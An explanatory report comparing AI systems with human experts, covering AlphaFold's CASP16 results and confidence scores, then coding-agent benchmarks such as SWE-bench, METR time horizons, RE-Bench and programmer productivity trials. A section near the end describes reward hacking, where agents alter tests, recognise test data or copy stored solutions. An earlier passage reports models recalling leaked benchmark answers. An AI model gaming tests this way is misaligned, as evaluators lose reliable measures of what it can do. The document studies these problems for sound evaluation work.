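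DeepMind did not enter CASP16, but Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University submitted predictions from the public AlphaFold 3 server (Elofsson 2025, *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*). The human groups could use the same server, so its results show what anyone could achieve without special skill.

### Single proteins

*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that at least one group had predicted the correct overall fold for each of the 42 single-protein targets in CASP16's main phase. The AlphaFold 3 server's first-choice predictions averaged 87.1 on GDT_TS, the 0-to-100 score for closeness to the measured structure, compared with about 85.5 for AlphaFold 2.

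Prediction accuracy has levelled off. The median score of the best prediction for each target was already above 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and hardly changed in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the limit is now mostly experimental error in the measured structures. The plateau alone is weak evidence for this, since most groups relied on AlphaFold and could all have stalled at the same point. But Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed less well with lower-quality laboratory structures, though this may be partly because large, complicated proteins are hard both to measure and to predict. More direct evidence comes from three targets where an assessor compared the predictions with the raw data and could suggest improvements to the laboratory's structure.

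Other errors were clearly in the predictions. One target was a shortened piece of a virus protein. In the laboratory, the cut end folded back against the rest of the protein, but most models showed it as a long, straight helix. Yuan and colleagues suspect that current methods change their predictions too little when researchers cut or mutate a sequence.

The highest-scoring entrant for single proteins in CASP16 was an automatic program, Yang-Server, although human groups had led servers for much of CASP's history. Yang-Server combined AlphaFold with a more thorough search for related sequences. To test the value of human judgement, Elofsson submitted a second set of predictions, chosen from extra AlphaFold 3 runs partly by inspecting the models, but they were no better than the automatic ones. As in 2020, experts contributed mainly by designing the programs.

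### Protein complexes

A complex consists of two or more molecules bound together. The big advance in predicting complexes came in CASP15, in 2022, after DeepMind released a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained on them. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90% of the complexes in CASP15 had at least one successful model, up from 31% in 2020. CASP16 had 40 complexes and brought only a modest further improvement.

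A common measure for complexes is DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1:

DockQ = (f + 1 ÷ (1 + (i ÷ 1.5)²) + 1 ÷ (1 + (s ÷ 8.5)²)) ÷ 3

Here f is the fraction of the real contacts between two molecules that the model reproduces, i is the error at the surface where they touch, and s is the error in the smaller molecule's position when the larger one is lined up with the measured structure. Both errors are in ångströms. A model with an f of 0.5, an i of 3 and an s of 8.5 scores (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.4. The usual thresholds are 0.23 for acceptable quality, 0.49 for medium and 0.80 for high.

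AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.53 and a standard AlphaFold 2 server averaged 0.46, although AlphaFold 2 reached AlphaFold 3's level when researchers generated thousands of models per target. The leading groups beat AlphaFold 3's default predictions by improving the input and generating many more models. Still, most groups scored below 0.5 on about half of the targets.

Antibodies were the hardest targets. An antibody shares no evolutionary history with the molecule it binds, so AlphaFold lacks its usual clues about which parts touch. CASP16 had eight of these targets, three of them involving nanobodies, a small type of antibody. On five of the eight, even the 95th-percentile score was 0.25 or lower, so nearly all attempts failed or came close to failing.

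One human group, kozakovvajda, succeeded on more than 60% of the eight targets. It used docking, an older technique in which a program tries to fit two shapes together in many positions. According to *Modeling Protein–Protein and Protein–Ligand Interactions by the ClusPro Team in CASP16*, the group added candidates from AlphaFold, then used AlphaFold 2 to refine and rescore them all. For a nanobody attached to human haemoglobin, its best model scored 0.83, where the 95th percentile was 0.20. Zhang and colleagues caution that eight targets are too few to establish a breakthrough. It is also unclear how much docking contributed. But the group clearly outperformed AlphaFold 3 on these targets, even when AlphaFold 3 had many attempts.

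The scores for complexes also depend on information that biologists often lack. In the main phase, the organisers told entrants how many copies of each molecule the complex contained. In a separate phase without this information, AlphaFold 3's first-choice model had the right numbers for 14 of 41 complexes, and at least one of its five submitted models had them right for 22.

### RNA

Specialists kept a lead over AlphaFold in predicting RNA structure. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, assessed 65 groups on 42 targets containing RNA or DNA, and the top three were all human groups. On single RNA molecules, the winner, Vfold, had an average TM-score of 0.51, compared with 0.46 for AlphaFold 3. Both are close to 0.45, the assessors' threshold for an acceptable overall fold, so even the winner's predictions were not good on average.

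Most successes depended on a known structure that could serve as a template. At least one group predicted an acceptable fold for 21 of the 36 single-molecule targets, and 19 of those had a template. AlphaFold 3 does not search for RNA templates, which may explain why it ranked poorly on targets with templates. For some of the other targets, the scientific literature contained experimental clues that a standard automatic search missed.

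Vfold combined AlphaFold 3 with a traditional physics-based method, so the contest did not simply pit people against AlphaFold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think deep learning does worse on RNA mainly because it has far fewer known RNA structures to train on. The main public archive added just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

AlphaFold 3 also made errors that no specialist would make. When Elofsson used it to model complexes of several RNA molecules, 309 of 420 models had overlapping molecules, which is physically impossible. The server flags such clashes, so users can discard these models.

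### Drug-like molecules and changing shapes

AlphaFold 3 did best against its rivals at predicting how small, drug-like molecules bind to a protein. Two drug companies supplied data on 228 complexes, and AlphaFold 3 outperformed every group participating in CASP, which ran it only for comparison. The model's median error was just over 1 ångström, but some large errors raised the average to nearly 2.

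Specialists in the field usually count an error below 2.5 ångströms as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want an error of 1 ångström or less, and about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions have larger errors. The targets were also fairly easy, because they were well-known drug targets and similar complexes were already public. Accuracy falls sharply for unfamiliar targets.

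Drug designers also need to know how strongly a molecule binds. CASP16 scored predictions of this with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of molecules:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

The result was only 0.42. If there are no ties, this means 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Entrants did no better when the organisers gave them the measured structures, so errors in the predicted structures were not the main problem.

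Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work. Of ten CASP16 targets with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one of those five had an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

### What changed in 2026

The organisers aimed CASP17, the 2026 round, at these weaknesses. In their call for targets, they told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold 3 already models well is probably not hard enough. Average scores from CASP17 will be difficult to compare with those from earlier rounds, since lower scores could simply mean harder targets.

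CASP (2026) scheduled the assessors' results for release the day before its conference opened on 30 November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an early account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. Their information came from the centre itself. The team's program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects among their models. It reportedly came first for single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes, the category that includes antibodies.

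For complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA, the team claims first place only among servers, which suggests that at least one expert group ranked higher. For the other categories, the article doesn't say whether the winning entry was a server. It also gives ranks without scores, so the winning antibody predictions may have been accurate or only better than everyone else's. CASP16's results on RNA and antibodies therefore remain the clearest evidence that experts still lead servers in any area.

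Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind launched to build on AlphaFold, makes much stronger claims for IsoDDE, a drug design engine it announced in February 2026. The company says IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of drug-like molecules bound to proteins. On 334 antibody complexes, it claims 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions. It also says IsoDDE predicts binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based methods.

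These are the company's own results, and Runs N' Poses, unlike CASP, is not a blind test, because its structures were already published. It is also hard to tell from the ratios how often IsoDDE is right. If AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 10% of a set of antibody complexes, a system with 2.3 times its success rate would still fail on 77%.

John Moult, CASP's co-founder, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that some members left the company, while others joined Isomorphic Labs or different Google projects. The public server and database remain available. Moult was not surprised by the break-up, but he added that a "whole string" of related problems are not fully solved, such as how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them.

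### How well do the confidence scores warn of errors?

A less accurate system can still be useful if its users know when to distrust it. AlphaFold 3 provides four main confidence scores. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) explains them for biologists.

| Score | Scale | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT | 0 to 100, higher is better | Accuracy of the structure around each atom |
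| pTM | 0 to 1, higher is better | Accuracy of the overall shape |
| ipTM | 0 to 1, higher is better | Whether the molecules in a complex are in the right places relative to one another |
| PAE | Ångströms, lower is better | Error in the position of one part relative to another |

As a rule, an ipTM above 0.8 indicates a good prediction and one below 0.6 a poor one.

AlphaFold's own scores work well for choosing between models of a single protein. In one CASP16 exercise, entrants had to pick the best of about 8,000 AlphaFold models per protein. On the 24 proteins where the models differed most, choosing by AlphaFold 2's score typically lost only about 0.02 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that general coding agents could predict protein structures reasonably well with access to databases,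 but were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

For complexes, AlphaFold's confidence scores are good at ranking models but are easy to misread as probabilities. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) tested 62,681 AlphaFold 3 models of 1,257 antibody complexes. They found that expecting about 80 of 100 models with an ipTM of 0.8 to be right overestimates the number of successes, especially when success means high quality. A single ipTM cannot give the right probability for every quality standard, because fewer models pass a stricter one.

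Sagadinov and colleagues corrected the scores by using complexes with known structures to estimate how often models with a given ipTM pass each threshold. For antibodies, 50 models with known accuracy were enough to improve on the raw score. But a correction based on general complexes did worse than the raw score at two of the three thresholds when they applied it to a different collection. Biologists who study an unusual kind of complex therefore need some measured examples of that kind before they can treat the scores as probabilities.

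Confident predictions can be very accurate. *Plato-Bio* (2026) compared AlphaFold's models of myoglobin and the two chains of haemoglobin with laboratory structures. AlphaFold's average confidence score (pLDDT) was at least 97.5 out of 100 for each model, and the models differed from the laboratory structures by 0.27 to 0.52 ångströms. But these are among the most thoroughly studied proteins, and AlphaFold learned from published structures, so this was an easy test.

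A high score is also of little use for questions other than the one it was designed for. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 was no better at predicting how a mutation changes a protein's shape when the protein had a high pLDDT. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody–Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) found an average correlation of −0.02 between AlphaFold 3's ipTM and measured binding strength, so a drug developer who ranked antibodies by ipTM would learn almost nothing about which ones bind best.

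### What structural biologists still do

Biologists can use what they know to improve a prediction before the program runs. They decide which section of a long protein to model, and can use laboratory methods such as mass spectrometry to find out how many copies of each molecule a complex contains. They may also know which metal ions or other small components it contains. One CASP16 target, a filament made of a human defensive protein, had phosphates trapped between its units. The entrants did not know about the phosphates, and none predicted the arrangement correctly.

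Biologists also have to judge whether a model is good enough for their purpose. In *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, the scientists who had measured the structures checked the predictions for the features that matter to each protein's function. Predictions for several complexes, including two with antibodies, were accurate enough to support conclusions about biology, while two other antibody targets remained difficult. The scientists could tell which predictions were accurate because they had measurements to compare them with. Most new complexes have no such measurements, which helps to explain why Hill and Stein found that experimental work had hardly slowed since AlphaFold's release.

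### How the verdict depends on the task

If CASP16's entrants stand in for the skilled adults of the Levels of AGI scale, Elofsson's figures for the AlphaFold 3 server's official rank give these percentiles:

| Task | Rank | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Single proteins, all | 13th of 110 | 88 |
| Single proteins, hardest | 38th of 110 | 65 |
| Protein complexes, all | 10th of 81 | 88 |
| Protein complexes, hardest | 35th of 81 | 57 |
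| Single RNA and DNA molecules | 9th of 64 | 86 |
| RNA and DNA complexes | 8th of 32 | 75 |

By this measure, AlphaFold 3 narrowly misses the 90th-percentile threshold for "Expert" on single proteins, where its predictions are often as accurate as experiments allow. It ranks almost as high on RNA, where most of its predictions are poor. The percentiles are misleading because the other entrants could use AlphaFold 3 too, and because tiny differences in accuracy can move an entrant many places. They also depend on the scoring rule. Abriata and Dal Peraro note that AlphaFold 3 rises to second place for single proteins when only each group's first-choice model counts.

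Accuracy is a better guide to AlphaFold's level, which differs by task. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a typical single protein at expert level or above. For complexes, AlphaFold 3 matches most specialist groups but not the best, and it often gets antibody complexes wrong. It beat all the specialists at placing familiar kinds of drug-like molecules, but nobody in CASP16 could reliably predict how strongly they bind. Its results for RNA rule out a claim of expertise at predicting the structure of every kind of molecule in a cell. AlphaFold also does only one part of the work of structural biology as a whole.

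A laboratory studying an ordinary bacterial protein can usually rely on AlphaFold's prediction if the confidence scores are high. AlphaFold is less dependable for companies developing antibodies, which need the kind of predictions that AlphaFold 3 most often gets wrong.

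## How are coding agents compared with programmers in tests?

Many different programs can do the same job well, so people who test coding agents have to choose a human standard. They have no equivalent of the laboratory measurements that CASP uses to score predicted proteins. Programming contests rank agents against people solving the same problems. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, checks whether an agent's fix passes the tests that came with a programmer's fix. METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, times professionals on a task and then checks whether agents can complete it. Its RE-Bench gives experts and agents the same number of hours and compares their results.

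### Contests and ratings

In a programming contest, entrants write short programs to solve precisely stated problems, and an automatic judge runs each program on hidden test data. The best-known contest for university students is the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Teams of three share one computer for five hours, and the team that solves the most problems wins. Ties go to the team with the lower total time, which includes a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solves.

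At the 2025 ICPC final, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI, the system had the same five hours as the students. It got 11 problems right at the first attempt and needed nine attempts for the hardest. The problems were new, so nobody could have published the answers beforehand. The human teams were also very strong, having beaten most of their rivals in earlier rounds. But the contestants were all students, and each team of three shared one keyboard, so they could type only one program at a time, whereas an AI system can work on all 12 problems at once.

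Websites such as Codeforces hold contests every few days and give each regular entrant a rating. The ratings work much as they do in chess. For two entrants, A and B:

chance that A finishes ahead of B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

An entrant rated 400 points above an opponent has a 91% chance of finishing ahead of them. Against 100 opponents all rated 400 points lower, that entrant should expect about nine to do better, and so to finish about tenth. Coming third would raise the entrant's rating, and coming thirtieth would lower it.

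AI companies usually estimate a model's rating by running it on past contests. In early 2025 OpenAI put its o3 model at 2724, around the 99.8th percentile of Codeforces competitors. That result is now old, and the percentile has the same weakness as in the invented contest with 40,000 beginners, because many people with Codeforces ratings are students or hobbyists. The rating is more informative because it reflects the opponents' strength as well as their number.

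Some contests set problems with no known perfect answer and reward the best solution found. In July 2025, the Japanese site AtCoder held a ten-hour final of this kind. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak came first and OpenAI's entry came second. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result is weak evidence of what they can do now.

Contest problems are short and self-contained. Programmers at work more often change large codebases that other people wrote, and contests do not test this.

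### Repairing real projects

SWE-bench tests coding agents on tasks from 12 open-source projects written in Python. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark's developers built each task from a problem report that the project's programmers had already resolved and the code as it stood before the fix. The agent receives both and has to change the code to solve the problem.

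Two sets of tests then check the agent's fix. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The second checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else, using tests that pass on the old code and should still pass after a correct fix. The agent sees neither set and gets credit only if every test passes.

The human standard is the original programmer's fix, which scores 100% because the tests come from the same change to the project. An agent that scores 80% has fixed 80% of a set of bugs that programmers had already fixed.

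Many of the original tasks were unfair because the report was too vague to show what the programmer wanted or the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers judging each one independently. The remaining 500 tasks became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used widely to advertise new models.

"Verified" in SWE-bench Verified means that engineers reviewed the tasks, not that they attempted them. They judged whether the tasks were clear and the tests fair, and estimated that about nine in ten fixes would take someone who knew the code under an hour. The review did not measure how many of the 500 tasks a typical engineer would get right. An engineer new to the project would probably miss some, partly for the same reasons that agents do.

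Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless plots SWE-bench Verified against a "human baseline", and reports that models' scores rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. These are percentages of the baseline. The best score in early 2026 was 80.9% of the tasks. The baseline cannot have come from the engineers' review, which collected opinions about the tasks and did not score people.

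### Faulty tests and leaked answers

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

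| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct fix need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the report never mentions | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of code use Python's type hints, which are notes on what kind of data each variable holds. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the report. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another task, the original change had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The report described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

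These faults put a rough limit on what an honest solver could score. 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so if an agent or a person failed all of those and passed everything else:

highest score = 100 × (500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%

The best model was less than three points below this limit. The limit is approximate, because a solver might guess the missing details and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% figure does not represent the whole benchmark, since the audit covered the tasks most likely to be faulty.

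Models could also pass a faulty task by remembering the answer. The 12 projects are public, and AI companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter that the report did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

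To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal details they should not have known. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to give the text of the report and the exact correction. The test shows that answers had leaked, but it doesn't measure how much the leaks raised scores.

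Leaked solutions undermine comparisons between models and programmers more than comparisons among models. If every model was trained on roughly the same public code, their ranking may still be about right. But the programmers who first fixed these bugs had to work out the solutions, which is much harder than reproducing them from training data.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks. Some come from companies' private code, which models are much less likely to have been trained on. OpenAI has reported results only on the public part. The same questioning found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

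Agents score lower on other recent tests of changes to real projects. The best late-2026 results include Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE and the 45.5% that Cognition reported for the leading model on FrontierCode 2.0. Like SWE-bench, these tests measure agents against requirements that experts set.

### How METR times people

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in 50% of attempts. Task length is the time a person with the relevant expertise needs, not the time the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

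METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR hires professionals in these fields. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. In the original experiments, they could earn bonuses for success or speed, and each attempt had an eight-hour limit.

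METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. An ordinary average would give two and a half hours.

For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

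### From timings to a horizon

Each agent attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that success becomes steadily less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction in the brackets is 1, so the chance of success is one half. The chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve when human time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance.

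Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that take people one hour and 20% of those that take 16 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the shorter tasks and 1 to 4 on the longer ones. Under the formula, each doubling of the human time divides the odds by the same number. Four doublings, from one hour to 16, divide the odds by 16, so each doubling halves them. The odds are therefore even on tasks that take people four hours.

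| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent's 50% horizon is four hours, and b is 1. Its 80% horizon, which METR also publishes for real models, is only one hour. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the shorter figure. With real data, a computer finds the h and b that best fit the passes and failures on all the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the results depend heavily on the assumed curve, so a new model needs to solve only one more task to stay on the trend.

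GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its reliability varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who knew which tasks suited the model could therefore have relied on it for some and not used it for others.

Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may not be equally hard for an agent either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human completion time. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes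 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid early growth in horizons.

### What a human hour means here

METR times professionals who are new to the task, like a freelancer or someone in the first week of a job. A programmer who has worked on a project for years might need far less time for the same change. METR therefore thinks it probably overestimates how long the work takes in practice. It warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

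There is also a bias in the other direction, because a task's length is averaged over successful attempts only. People who gave up or ran out of time might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

In the same reanalysis, ErnestScribbler tested what would happen if the timings were consistently too long or too short by the typical difference between one person and another. Horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimate of ten hours could have been anywhere from about four to 23. But the time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, because if every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the rate of growth stays the same. The growth rate could be wrong, though, if METR's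 timings were further off for long tasks than for short ones. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Leaving out failed attempts also makes it hard to compare a 50% success rate with human performance. An agent that succeeded half the time on a four-hour task would be as reliable as the professionals who tried it if half of them failed, but much less reliable if nearly all of them succeeded. A horizon measures the difficulty of the work an agent can do, but not how the agent would rank among the people who do that work.

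### The latest horizons

Early horizons were short enough to measure well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that, as of March 2025, models almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under four minutes but struggled with long sequences of steps. The best model's horizon was under an hour. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks and found that it hardly changed the long-run trend (METR, 2026). Horizons had doubled about every 196 days on both the old and the new tasks.

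Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, but that fits only the more recent models. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year, compared with less than fourfold when doubling every 196 days.

By early 2026 the best models were solving most of METR's hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which is over three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate.

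The interval is so wide because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent passes nearly all the tasks, a horizon of 15 hours fits the results almost as well as one of 60. There are also few very long tasks, and the times humans would need for them are more often guesses. METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement is, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

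Technical choices also matter more in this range. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's ability, but could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. METR concluded, partly from information provided by Anthropic, that the model was probably on trend. It also concluded that the model was unlikely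 to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

METR responded by building longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly ...*, whose full title adds that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information. Horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year if the trend continues.

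In January, Cotra expected the best horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would be longer than a working week of about 40 hours. The November figure comes from a different set of tasks, so it is not a clean test of the forecast, but progress has clearly been at the fast end of what a well-informed forecaster expected.

Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, which makes the new figure less reliable. Measuring the times would be expensive, since it would mean paying several professionals for a week or more per task. Experts' estimates for the office tasks in *APEX-Agents*, which took under two hours, were 24% too long on average. Nobody has shown how accurate such estimates are for work that lasts weeks. If they were also 24% too long, a 40-hour horizon would be about 32 hours, which would still be a very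 large advance on the previous year.

The November tests also included the judgement tasks on which models did poorly. In one, models had to design evaluations. METR could use none of the results, but it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There were too few judgement tasks to estimate a rate of improvement.

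### Equal hours on RE-Bench

Time horizons use human time to measure difficulty, but they do not have people and agents compete directly. METR had done that in RE-Bench, released in November 2024. The benchmark has seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. Each person or agent starts with a working but mediocre solution and tries to improve its score. The starting solution scores 0, and a strong solution by an expert scores 1.

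Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the strong solution in 24%. The best agents of the time, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had the same total hours as the experts to work on the same tasks.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
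| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

Whether the AI agents or the experts did better depended on the time limit. The agents did far better in the two-hour comparison, but the experts did far better in the longest one. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they had usually made some progress while the experts were still reading the code, but the experts made better use of the extra hours.

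For people, the 32-hour budget meant the best result from four separate eight-hour attempts, so no one worked on a task for 32 hours. Counting only the best attempt favours a group whose results vary widely, and a single expert working for four days might have done better or worse. Agents' time could also be divided, for example into many short runs, with only the best run counted. METR compared the experts with whichever division worked best for the agents.

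These results come from agents that are two years old and far weaker than current ones. On *TasteVal* in late 2026, even the best human attempts needed more than twice as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result. Experts have therefore lost their advantage on long time budgets, at least in that kind of research. But a claim that an agent beats experts is still incomplete without the number of hours each side had.

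### When agents exploit the scoring

Software scores most of these tests, and an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work. It might change the tests, write a program that recognises the test data and returns the expected answers, or find a stored copy of the solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a bigger problem for coding agents than for AlphaFold, because a coding agent can run programs and alter files on the machine where the test takes place.

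METR looks for such cases with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. Undetected cases inflate an agent's horizon. On the curve in the worked example, an agent that passed half of the 16-hour tasks would have a horizon of 16 hours. If reviewers rejected one in five of those passes, its success rate on those tasks would fall to 40% and, with the same slope, its horizon would fall to 10.7 hours.

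Rejecting the passes may also be too harsh, since an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Closing the loophole and running the agent again would be fairer, but that takes time, and METR already needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model.

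## Do test results for coding agents hold up in real software work?

In early 2025 the best AI models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, according to METR (2026). Most experts therefore expected AI tools to save programmers time. METR tested this on programmers' own work and found that the tools slowed them down. More recent evidence mostly suggests gains, but AI seems to increase how much code people write more than how much software they finish.

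### A trial with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the contributors had five years of experience on their project, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

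change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

After adjustment for task difficulty, tasks took 19% longer with AI, so a two-hour task would have taken about 2 hours 23 minutes. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting average cuts of 39% and 38%.

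Becker and colleagues had programmers define their tasks before the coin toss because AI can inflate other measures, such as lines of code, without getting more work done. But the trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%. It also measured how much AI helped people, not whether an agent could do the tasks alone.

Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues think that the programmers' long experience and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown, and that AI might save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

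### Why the follow-up was hard to run

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. METR (2026) reports the results from more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Period | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

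Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out a slowdown. They probably underestimate AI's benefit, because programmers had become reluctant to work without it. Some declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks that they were unwilling to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

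In a made-up example, a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The average saving is 24%. If the programmer leaves those two out of the trial, it measures a saving of only 10%.

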